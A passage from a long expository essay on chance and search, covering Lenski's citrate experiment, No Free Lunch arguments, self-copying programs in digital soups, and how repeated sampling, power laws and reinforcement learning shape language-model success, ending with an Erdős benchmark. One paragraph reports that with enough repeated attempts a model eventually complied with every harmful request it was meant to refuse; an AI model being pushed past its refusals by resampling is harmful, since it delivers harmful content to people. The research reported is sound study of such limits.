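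The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. According to Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, this inability is one of the species' defining traits. For about 15 years, none of the populations could eat the citrate. By generation 31,500, bacteria in one population could, and their descendants took over the flask.

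In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested two explanations for the delay. The first was that citrate use needed one extremely rare mutation, in which case the hazard rate was constant and the population that got it was lucky. The second was that it needed an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that had already acquired certain other mutations. Biologists call this kind of dependence on earlier events *historical contingency*.

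Blount revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced them significantly more often. Waiting alone would have given early and late bacteria the same chance, so some change by generation 20,000 had made the innovation more likely. In The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*, Lenski called this "perhaps the most rigorous, clear-cut demonstration" of contingency in evolution.

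Finding no citrate users among 17.4 × 10^12 cells suggests only that the expected number was below about 3, which means an early rate below one per 6 trillion cells. The ancestor may still have been able to make the change.

*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally switches it on only when there is no oxygen. Genetic work later showed that a copying error had put a second copy of this gene beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The bacteria used citrate only weakly at first, and further mutations improved their ability. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the lineage also had to retain its potential for the change until competition from other useful mutations had died down. By 2018 the experiment had run for 30 years, and the other eleven populations still could not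 use citrate.

Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute that citrate use is as rare as this suggests. In 2016 they and a colleague grew *E. coli* with citrate as its main food and obtained 46 independent citrate users, with the first mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde argue that the lack of further cases in Lenski's flasks has given a misleading impression. The 2016 result shows how much the wait for a new ability depends on how strongly the environment rewards it.

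On either account, the bacteria gained an ability that nobody had specified, and selection could not have favoured the steps towards it for resembling a future citrate eater. The bacteria gained this ability by changing when they make an existing protein. Lenski's experiment is therefore evidence that cumulative selection works without a target, but it does not show how the first protein of a new fold arose.

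### No free lunch

Dembski's more general reply was a mathematical form of Hoyle's complaint about the environment. It draws on theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. A problem's *landscape* gives every possible outcome a score, such as how well an organism with a certain gene reproduces. As *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) summarises the result, no search method does better than random search when its performance is averaged over all possible landscapes.

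The reason is easiest to see with four boxes, each either full or empty, which makes 16 possible landscapes. Suppose you open boxes A and B, find both full, and guess that C is full too. A and B are both full in four of the 16 landscapes, and C is full in two of those and empty in the other two, so your guess is right half the time. The same holds whatever you have found and whichever unopened box you choose next. Averaged over all 16 landscapes, therefore, no strategy beats picking unopened boxes at random.

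Dembski treated evolution as one such search. He argued that it can beat blind chance only if the landscape happens to suit it, and that suitable landscapes are a tiny share of the possible ones. In his view, finding a suitable landscape by chance would be at least as hard as finding the organism, so the improbability remains and a designer is the best explanation.

This argument treats the actual landscape as a random draw from all possible ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that, across all possible landscapes, any search method's total losses to random search equal its total gains. All methods therefore have the same expected performance if every landscape is equally likely. This also holds for some uneven distributions, but not in general. Wolpert had earlier dismissed Dembski's use of the theorems as "written in jello".

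If all fitness landscapes were equally likely, each of the Weasel program's 10^40 strings would have a random score. METHINKS IT IS LIKE B WEASEL, one letter from the target, would be no more likely to score well than gibberish, so selecting high-scoring strings would not help find better ones. In real proteins, however, changing one amino acid often has a small effect, and most of the random DNA sequences that Yona and colleagues tested were at most one mutation from a working switch. Evolution can exploit such regularities. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) lists work on several broad classes of problems for which the theorems do not hold.

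Dembski can still ask why the world has such helpful regularities. Hoyle came to a similar question, and suspected that a "superintellect" had arranged the properties of the carbon atom. But this question is about the laws of physics, and nobody knows what other laws were possible or how likely each was, so we can't call the actual laws improbable.

### Before anything could copy itself

Natural selection needs something that copies itself and passes on its variations. The first such thing had to arise through chance and ordinary chemistry alone, so Hoyle's question about the origin of life remains open. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) estimates how hard it would have been for a first cell to assemble on the early Earth and finds formidable barriers. Endres treats the idea that aliens seeded the Earth with life as speculative but logically possible.

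Many researchers suspect that life began with RNA, which can both carry information and speed up reactions. In *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, Totani (2020) takes 40 to 100 units as the minimum length for a strand that might copy itself. RNA has four kinds of unit, so there are about 10^24 possible strands of 40 units and about 10^60 of 100. Random reactions might not be expected to produce such a strand around any of the 10^22 stars in the observable universe, but Totani argues that the whole universe probably contains more than 10^100 Sun-like stars. Life could then be expected to begin somewhere, and any living observers would have to be in a place where it had.

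With that many attempts, almost any small chance per star is enough for life to arise somewhere, so we can infer little from our own existence about how small the chance is. The chance depends on how many different RNA strands can copy themselves and on which strands natural chemistry tends to make. Nobody has measured what share of random RNA strands can copy themselves. *The Imperatives of Cosmic Biology* (2010), which argues that life originated in space, cites estimates between 10^−100 and 10^−40,000 for the chance of the crucial molecules forming, but allows that the chance of life arising from non-life may be "indeterminate".

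## Self-copying programs from random code

Researchers have counted how many random strings can copy themselves in a few computer languages, but nobody has yet done the same for RNA. In this version of the argument, the monkey types code and a computer runs it, which changes the odds even for programs that only print text.

### A monkey at a computer

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, give the example of a 1,000-digit string that repeats 01. A monkey at a typewriter has to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row to produce it, but a monkey at a computer needs only 21, because the program "print '01' 500 times;" outputs it. On a 50-key keyboard, this raises the chance of producing the string from 10^−1,699 to 10^−36. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees would, on average, type the program about 10^77 times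 before the heat death of the universe.

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the basic idea in 1960 as part of a general theory of inductive reasoning, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, developed it further in the 1970s. The *algorithmic probability* of a string is the chance that a computer fed with random bits will print that string and stop. A particular program of n bits has a chance of 2^−n of coming up. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* adds up these chances:

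m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum covers every program p that prints the string x and then halts, and |p| is the program's length in bits. No valid program may be the beginning of another, because otherwise the same random bits could count twice. The shortest program contributes the largest term, 2^−K, where K is its length in bits, known as the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Levin's coding theorem shows that the whole sum exceeds this term by at most a constant factor.

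Pi has a low K because a short program can generate its digits. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) mentions a 158-character C program that prints the first 2,400 digits. A program for a million digits need not be much longer, and the table below uses a length of 200 characters for it.

No known program of this kind produces *Hamlet*. A print command followed by the whole play is longer than the play. The best hope is a program that unpacks a compressed copy it contains. At Shannon's lowest estimate of 0.6 bits per character, that copy would take up 96,000 bits, plus the unpacking instructions, which the table leaves out.

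| Text | Chance if typed directly on 50 keys | Chance if typed as a program |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 digits of pi | 10^−4,078 | 10^−268 |
| A million digits of pi | 10^−1,699,000 | about 10^−340 |
| *Hamlet* (160,000 characters) | 10^−272,000 | 10^−29,000 at best |

Typing programs for a computer instead of the text itself reduces the exponent in the odds against producing a million digits of pi by a factor of about 5,000, and the exponent for *Hamlet* by a factor of at most about nine. The chimpanzees would still type neither program, since with 50 keys they could expect to match a specified string of only about 66 characters.

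Hector Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano claim in a 2013 demonstration on a sister site of MathWorld that a programming monkey could produce "to be or not to be" within the present age of the universe, while an ordinary monkey might take longer. This is doubtful, because in most languages a program that prints such a short phrase has to contain nearly all of it, plus a command to print it. Changing the language changes algorithmic probability by at most a constant factor, but for short texts that factor can matter more than anything else. Even a long text can become easy to produce in the right language, since a monkey could produce *Hamlet* in seconds if one key printed the whole play.

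Nobody can rule out a much shorter program for *Hamlet* by calculating K, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose K is above a billion bits. That is a contradiction, because only programs of more than a billion bits can print that string.

A low K is also a clue to a string's origin. *Organized Complexity* (2016) describes a walker who finds a million binary digits of pi carved on a tree. The chance of blind carving producing them is 2^−1,000,000, so the likely cause is a hoaxer or some physical mechanism equivalent to a short program. Dembski inferred a designer when a pattern had a short description and a tiny chance of arising by random assembly, but a short description also makes a simple unguided process a more plausible cause.

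Genes resemble programs in this respect, since they specify how to build a body rather than list its parts. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made from 16 square tiles, with genes that determine which tiles stick together. There are about 13 million such shapes, and all had the same fitness in the simulation. The 17 most symmetrical shapes are about a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30% of those that took over the simulated populations. Symmetrical shapes need fewer instructions, so more random genomes produce them.

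*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) cites a similar pattern in nature. For RNA of one length, about 10^12 structural types are possible, yet all 68 types in a database of working molecules are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection still had to pick the molecules that did something useful, but a structure's chance of appearing can be very different from its share of all possible structures.

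### Counting the copiers

Short programs can copy themselves. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza noticed that random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp. Researchers have since measured how rare such programs are in Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time.

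An Avida program is a string of instructions drawn from 26 kinds, one for each letter of the alphabet. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) recounts that the system's designers assumed self-copying programs were too rare to find by chance, so they started their experiments with handwritten ones. A standard handwritten program has 15 instructions. A thousand processors, each testing a million random programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find that particular program.

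C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, looked for any program that would do the job. They tested all 26^8, or 208,827,064,576, programs of eight instructions and found 914 that copy themselves. The target share is

914 / 208,827,064,576 ≈ 4.4 × 10^−9,

or one in 228 million. At a million programs a second, a single processor drawing them at random would find one in under four minutes on average. None of the 8 billion programs of seven instructions can copy itself, so eight is the minimum.

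Finding one of the 914 self-copying programs by chance is as hard as guessing 5.9 instructions exactly. All 914 contain the instructions that set aside memory, copy one instruction and split off the finished copy. The other instructions can vary somewhat.

All but 20 of the 914 self-copying programs differ from at least one other by a single instruction. Each program has only 200 such neighbours, so if the copiers were scattered at random among the 209 billion programs, the chance that even one pair would be neighbours is about one in 2,500. Because the copiers are clustered, a mutation has a fair chance of turning one into another, and evolution can exploit that kind of regularity.

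The copiers fall into two families that use different methods, and no chain of single mutations within the eight-instruction programs connects them. When C G and colleagues let each copier evolve separately, only one family gained new abilities. They also ran 200 contests in which all 914 copiers competed in a single population. In 131 of these, the eventual winner descended from one of the same three programs. This suggests that the fittest copiers tend to prevail when copiers are common, but that much depends on which one arises first when they are rare.

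### Biased typewriters

Random code produces self-copying programs more often when useful instructions are more likely to be drawn. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions, with every instruction equally likely, and found 58 that copied themselves. They then measured how often each instruction occurred in those 58 and drew another billion programs at those frequencies. This time they found 14,495 copiers, about 250 times as many.

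They had expected about 81 times as many. If equal frequencies give one unit of unpredictability per instruction, the new frequencies give 0.91. That is 0.09 units less per instruction, or 1.35 less over fifteen instructions. With 26 kinds of instruction, the chance should rise by a factor of 26^1.35, or about 81. This estimate ignores that certain instructions tend to occur together, which probably explains part of the difference.

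| Instructions per program | Copiers per billion, equal frequencies | Copiers per billion, frequencies found in copiers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2,300 | 380-fold |
| 15 | 58 | 14,495 | 250-fold |
| 30 | 106 | 2,970 | 28-fold |

The gain is smaller for programs of 30 instructions because most positions in them can hold almost any instruction, so all instructions appear about equally often in the copiers. The bias also has to suit the target. Random eight-instruction programs generated with the instruction frequencies of the 15-instruction copiers included only 158 copiers per billion. A typewriter that never typed the instruction for splitting off a copy would produce no copiers.

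Adami and LaBar could set these frequencies only because an unbiased search had already found some copiers. Before life began, there were no copiers to learn from. Some chemical building blocks do form far more often than others, and Adami and LaBar expect that this imbalance often hindered the first self-copying molecules but helped them in some places.

### A soup of random code

Avida has a built-in command for producing offspring. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether copying would arise without one. They used BFF, their extension of a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Each program is 64 bytes long. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, and two of those copy a single byte from one place to another.

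The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs made of random bytes. In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined code and splits it back into two programs. Because code and data occupy the same bytes, a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The computer also changes a few bytes at random. It doesn't score or remove any programs, so the experiment sets no goal for them.

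When a self-copying program takes over, most of the soup consists of near-identical programs, so it suddenly becomes much more compressible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used this jump in compressibility as their signal of a takeover. They did 1,000 runs of each of four kinds.

| Starting soup | Random changes to bytes | Rounds | Runs in which copiers took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 16,000 | 40% |
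| Random | No | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten copier | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs show that a copier present at the start could rarely explain a takeover. Takeovers also occurred in runs without random changes, so mutation was not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

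Two of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BFF* that the earlier experiments detected only takeovers, so a copier might have appeared and died out unnoticed. Their direct test runs a program beside random partners for five generations and checks how much of it survives. They then compared the soup with drawing programs at random.

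| Source of programs | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long. It can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so that a copy lands in the right place.

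A biased typewriter therefore finds copiers faster than the soup does. But the two fastest methods depend on somebody knowing which bytes are instructions. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing one byte in a hundred at each step, which is close to the soup's own rate of change. With all values equally likely, this took 440 million programs per copier, or about 90 times as many as the soup. So interaction is a better search method than unbiased mutation, but a worse one than mutation with a well-chosen bias. (Most of these tests used a version of BFF in which copying a byte also moves the reading position along, though Knierim and colleagues report very similar results in other versions.)

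The soup lets a self-copying program spread by overwriting the programs it meets. A copier found by random drawing remains a single copy because it never meets another program it could overwrite.

### How copying changes the arithmetic

If each random attempt succeeds with probability p, a blind search takes about n/p attempts to produce n successes, because each one has to arise separately. If a success can copy itself, only the first has to arise by chance, which takes about 1/p attempts. Repeated doubling then produces n copies in log₂ n rounds. At Avida's rate of one in 228 million, producing a billion copiers would take about 2 × 10^17 attempts by random search alone, but only about 228 million attempts and 30 doublings with copying.

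In the BFF soup, one program can become 131,072 in 17 doublings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the time a copier needs to fill half a soup grows roughly with the logarithm of the soup's size. When they placed the programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, the time grew with the length of the grid's sides.

A self-copying program can persist without anyone recognising or storing it, which a monkey's *Hamlet* would need. After the first success, the attempts are no longer independent, because each new copier depends on an earlier one. The same applies wherever successes can be passed on, such as when one AI agent shares a discovery with others.

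The first copier can still be lost. Even the handwritten one failed to take over within 128 rounds in 78% of the soups. When a copier is the second program in a pair, the first one runs before it and may destroy it, and a mutation can break it too. If a share s of new copiers become established, the chance of a takeover after N attempts is

1 − e^(−Nps),

which is the earlier formula with ps in place of p. At s = 0.22, the average wait is about 4.5 times longer than it would be if every copier survived. That is a minor correction when p itself may be uncertain by many powers of ten.

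Copying need not be very reliable. Suppose that in each round a copier either becomes two, with chance a, or disappears. Let q be the chance that its line eventually dies out. Either the copier disappears at once, or it doubles and both new lines die out, so

q = (1 − a) + aq².

If a is above one half, the solution is q = (1 − a)/a, and a survival rate of 22% requires only a = 0.56. If a is one half or less, every line eventually dies out, so a small change in reliability near that threshold determines whether a copier can spread.

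Once copiers spread, cumulative selection can improve them. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran random 32-byte programs on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided 524,288 programs into 32 populations and gave each population a polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of meeting a partner from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still had to do its own copying.

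The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes and had room for code that solved the tasks. Populations that never exchanged programs solved nothing harder than the simplest polynomials. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from anywhere in the system, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones.

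Evolving their own method of copying did not make the programs better at the tasks overall. In a comparison where the system copied the programs instead, they solved more of the harder tasks.

### Languages that make copying easy

The first self-copying program has to arise without copying, so copying can reduce only the number of attempts needed after that. The chance that a first copier arises depends heavily on the language it is written in. Adami and LaBar note that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence", copiers would be very easy to find.

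In a version of Forth, one of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a program whose first byte has a certain value copies that byte into its partner. One random program in 256 has that first byte, so a soup of 131,072 programs would contain about 500 such programs at the start. Programs that copied themselves in full soon developed from these one-byte copiers and took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds.

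SUBLEQ is at the other extreme, a language with a single instruction. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it is 60 bytes long. They devised a variant of the language that allows a 25-byte copier, but a random program has only about a 6 × 10^−61 chance of starting with those exact bytes. In both languages, copiers spread quickly when the researchers put one in the soup, but none arose from random code, even after billions of program runs.

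The experiments also help copiers in ways that an ordinary computer does not. Every program in the soup gets a partner to overwrite and runs again no matter how badly it failed. In the Z80 experiments, memory addresses wrap around, so a random program cannot crash by reaching outside its own tape. The processor's stack, a temporary store for data, begins at the far end of the partner program, so a single common instruction writes into the partner.

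An ordinary operating system keeps each program in its own protected memory and stops it if it tries to write elsewhere. To spread to other machines, a program must also find them, connect to them and get them to run it. None of these experiments tested whether random code could do any of this.

The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, was 376 bytes long. The chance of typing those exact bytes at random is about 10^−905. Other byte sequences would also have spread, so the chance of typing any one that works is higher, but nobody has measured it.

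## Language models given many attempts

Random code contained about 250 times as many self-copying programs when its instructions came up at more useful frequencies. Training a language model has the same kind of effect on a much larger scale. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training fits the model's token probabilities to human writing and code, so most of the text it samples is plausible, and even its wrong answers usually resemble correct ones.

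A language model can make p, the chance of success per attempt, high enough for repetition to help. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and a single bad token ruins it. If each token has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the whole answer has a chance of 0.9^1,000, or about 2 × 10^−46, and no feasible number of attempts will produce it. At 99% per token, the chance is one in 23,000, which is feasible for anyone who can run the model all night. At 99.9%, it is 37%, and a few attempts are enough.

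The infinite monkey theorem applies to a language model as long as every token keeps a probability above zero, but two common settings can prevent this. One is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every attempt gives the same answer. The other setting excludes the least likely tokens from each choice, so the model can never produce an answer that needs one of the excluded tokens.

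### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help language models solve problems. They used two sets of mathematical word problems, one set of formal proofs, one of competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in open-source software. Models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets, but only up to 250 in SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code. Every attempt at a problem began with the same instructions and no access to earlier attempts, so the model's training could guide the search but its earlier results could not.

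They reported *coverage*, or pass@k, which is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Model | Problems | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
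| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

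Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed at CodeContests because they were trained on less code. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts at a problem suggests only that the chance that any one attempt succeeds is below about 3 in 10,000. It could be just under that, or as small as the chance of solving the problem by typing at random.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so, as with the library of all texts, someone still has to recognize the correct one. For programming and formal proofs, a program can run tests or check the proof. The word problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. Taking the most common answer cannot find a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. When they raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from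 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems on which these methods picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

An automatic check has to be very reliable if it will face many attempts. If a test wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 bad answers will pass. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those problems out made little difference to their results. Tests can also reject correct answers. In 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues checked, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

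### Why the last problems take so long

After 250 attempts at each SWE-bench Lite problem, 44% of the problems remained unsolved. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, practically all of them would have been solved within 40 attempts, and the chance of 250 failures in a row would be 0.841^250, or about 2 × 10^−19. The chances must therefore differ greatly from problem to problem.

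Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what kind of difference would explain the coverage curves. On any single problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. Averaged over a whole set, however, failure usually falls as a *power law*, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of coverage, but this is almost equal to the share of failures once that share is small.)

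After k attempts, a model has solved almost all the problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and almost none of those whose p is well below 1/k. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. How quickly that share shrinks as k grows depends on how many problems have a very small p.

To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of p across the set, so that f(p)dp is the share of problems whose chance lies between p and p + dp. The share that fails all k attempts is

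F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is practically zero unless p is small, and for small p it is very nearly e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C p^(a−1), where C and a are positive constants. Then

F(k) ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(a−1) dp, for p from 0 to infinity.

Extending the range to infinity adds almost nothing, because e^(−kp) is already tiny. Now substitute u = kp. The factor p^(a−1) becomes u^(a−1) k^(1−a), and dp becomes du/k, so

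F(k) ≈ C k^(−a) ∫ e^(−u) u^(a−1) du = C Γ(a) k^(−a).

The remaining integral doesn't contain k, so it is a constant, Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function. The share of failures therefore falls like k^(−a), although the chance of failing any individual problem falls exponentially. When a is smaller, more problems have a chance of success near zero on each attempt, and extra attempts reduce the share of failures more slowly.

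The table compares a set of identical problems with two mixed sets, whose densities are exactly ap^(a−1) for all p from 0 to 1.

| Attempts | Unsolved if p is 1/2 for every problem | Unsolved if a = 1 (p evenly spread) | Unsolved if a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^−301 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^−3,010 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

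When p is evenly spread, the share of failures is exactly 1/(k + 1), the same as for a series of independent attempts with chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The two cases agree because a randomly chosen problem that is still unsolved after k attempts is probably a hard one, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(k + 2). For other values of a, this chance is roughly a/k when k is large. The failures don't change p, but they are evidence that it is likely to be small. For a monkey typing "banana", we know p in advance, so past failures give us no information about when it will succeed.

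Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the density near zero has this form. This explains why Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell faster than any power law. The model eventually complied with every harmful request, so no request had a near-zero chance of success. If a set includes impossible problems, the failure rate levels off at the proportion of problems that are impossible. For example, Brown and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of word problems, and the only one it never "solved" had a wrong answer in the answer key.

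It is less clear why so many sets of problems have this spread. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who design benchmarks aim for a range of difficulty, and that researchers take more notice of results that form a neat power law. If so, the exponent depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model, and there is no reason to expect the same exponent for tasks that nobody designed as a test.

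The theory also lets us estimate the exponent without running enough attempts to see the whole curve. We estimate p for each problem, fit a density to those estimates and calculate the exponent from the density. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. But the fit still depends on the shape we assume for the density where p is too small to measure.

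### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers can also train a model to raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable in future. This works like cumulative selection, since each round of training builds on the changes that the previous round made to the model's sampling distribution.

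Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems or only to solve in one attempt what it could already solve in many. They compared trained models with the base models from which training started, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

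Training can improve a model's results on a single attempt but worsen them over many. In an invented example with two problems, a base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt, average success rises from 5.5% to 30%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts, and with 256 its average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

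The answer to a mathematics problem may be just a number, so a model could guess it by luck given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On one set, the base model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5% of its attempts were right, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Lucky guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

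Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Some limit of this kind holds trivially because, as they point out, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would find a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Their claim is interesting because the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. If a base model had a 10^−12 chance of solving a problem and training raised it to one half, the solution would have been "in" the base model only in the sense that a cure for cancer is in the Library of Babel. They found almost no problems that only the trained models could solve, but they tested fairly small models that had received limited training.

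Their experiments also suggest why the training might miss hard problems. It used eight attempts per problem. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that any of the eight succeeds is only 0.08%, so the training nearly always has nothing to reward. Using 32 attempts raised the trained model's coverage slightly, but not above the base model's. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would raise it above that level.

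*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replied, in its full title, that such training can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum arranges training tasks to help the learner progress, often from easy to hard. In principle it can overcome the shortage of rewards, because practice on easier problems may raise p on a harder one until some attempts succeed. Like the Weasel program, a curriculum relies on rewarding intermediate steps.

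A model can also get past the limit by learning from another model's successes. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on reasoning that a stronger model had written, a method called distillation. Its coverage was well above its base model's at every number of attempts. The limit they found therefore applies to learning from a model's own rare successes, and it depends on how many attempts the training allows and how it chooses the problems.

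### Five old problems and 172 failures

A test from September 2026 shows what more attempts achieve on problems that nobody had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue in which 652 were still open. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software can check every step. The software can therefore recognise a correct proof, although a model may find an argument and then fail to translate it into Lean.

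Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models that had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, and its total across all attempts rose to five.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
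|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. For a set of a given size, the question is how small its largest number can be. Astra found that it can be smaller than Erdős conjectured.

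The extra attempts were expensive. The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. These figures also overstate what repetition added. Adamczewski and Bloom report in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software undercounted Astra's costs in the first run, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to about $550. One of them disproved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch AI left it out of the official score because it exceeded the limit. A single attempt per problem at the higher budget had therefore solved three of the five problems eventually solved, and the additional attempts solved only two more.

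The results suggest a wide spread in p, with two problems solved on every attempt, three on some attempts and 56 on none. A few attempts per problem can't show how hard those 56 are. If p were 1% for each of them, there would still be an 18% chance that all 172 attempts at them would fail. Another hundred attempts at each would then solve about 35 of them, for over $6 million at the average cost so far. If p were one in a million, the same number of attempts would almost certainly solve none. The value of further attempts depends on how p is distributed near zero, where it is hardest to measure.

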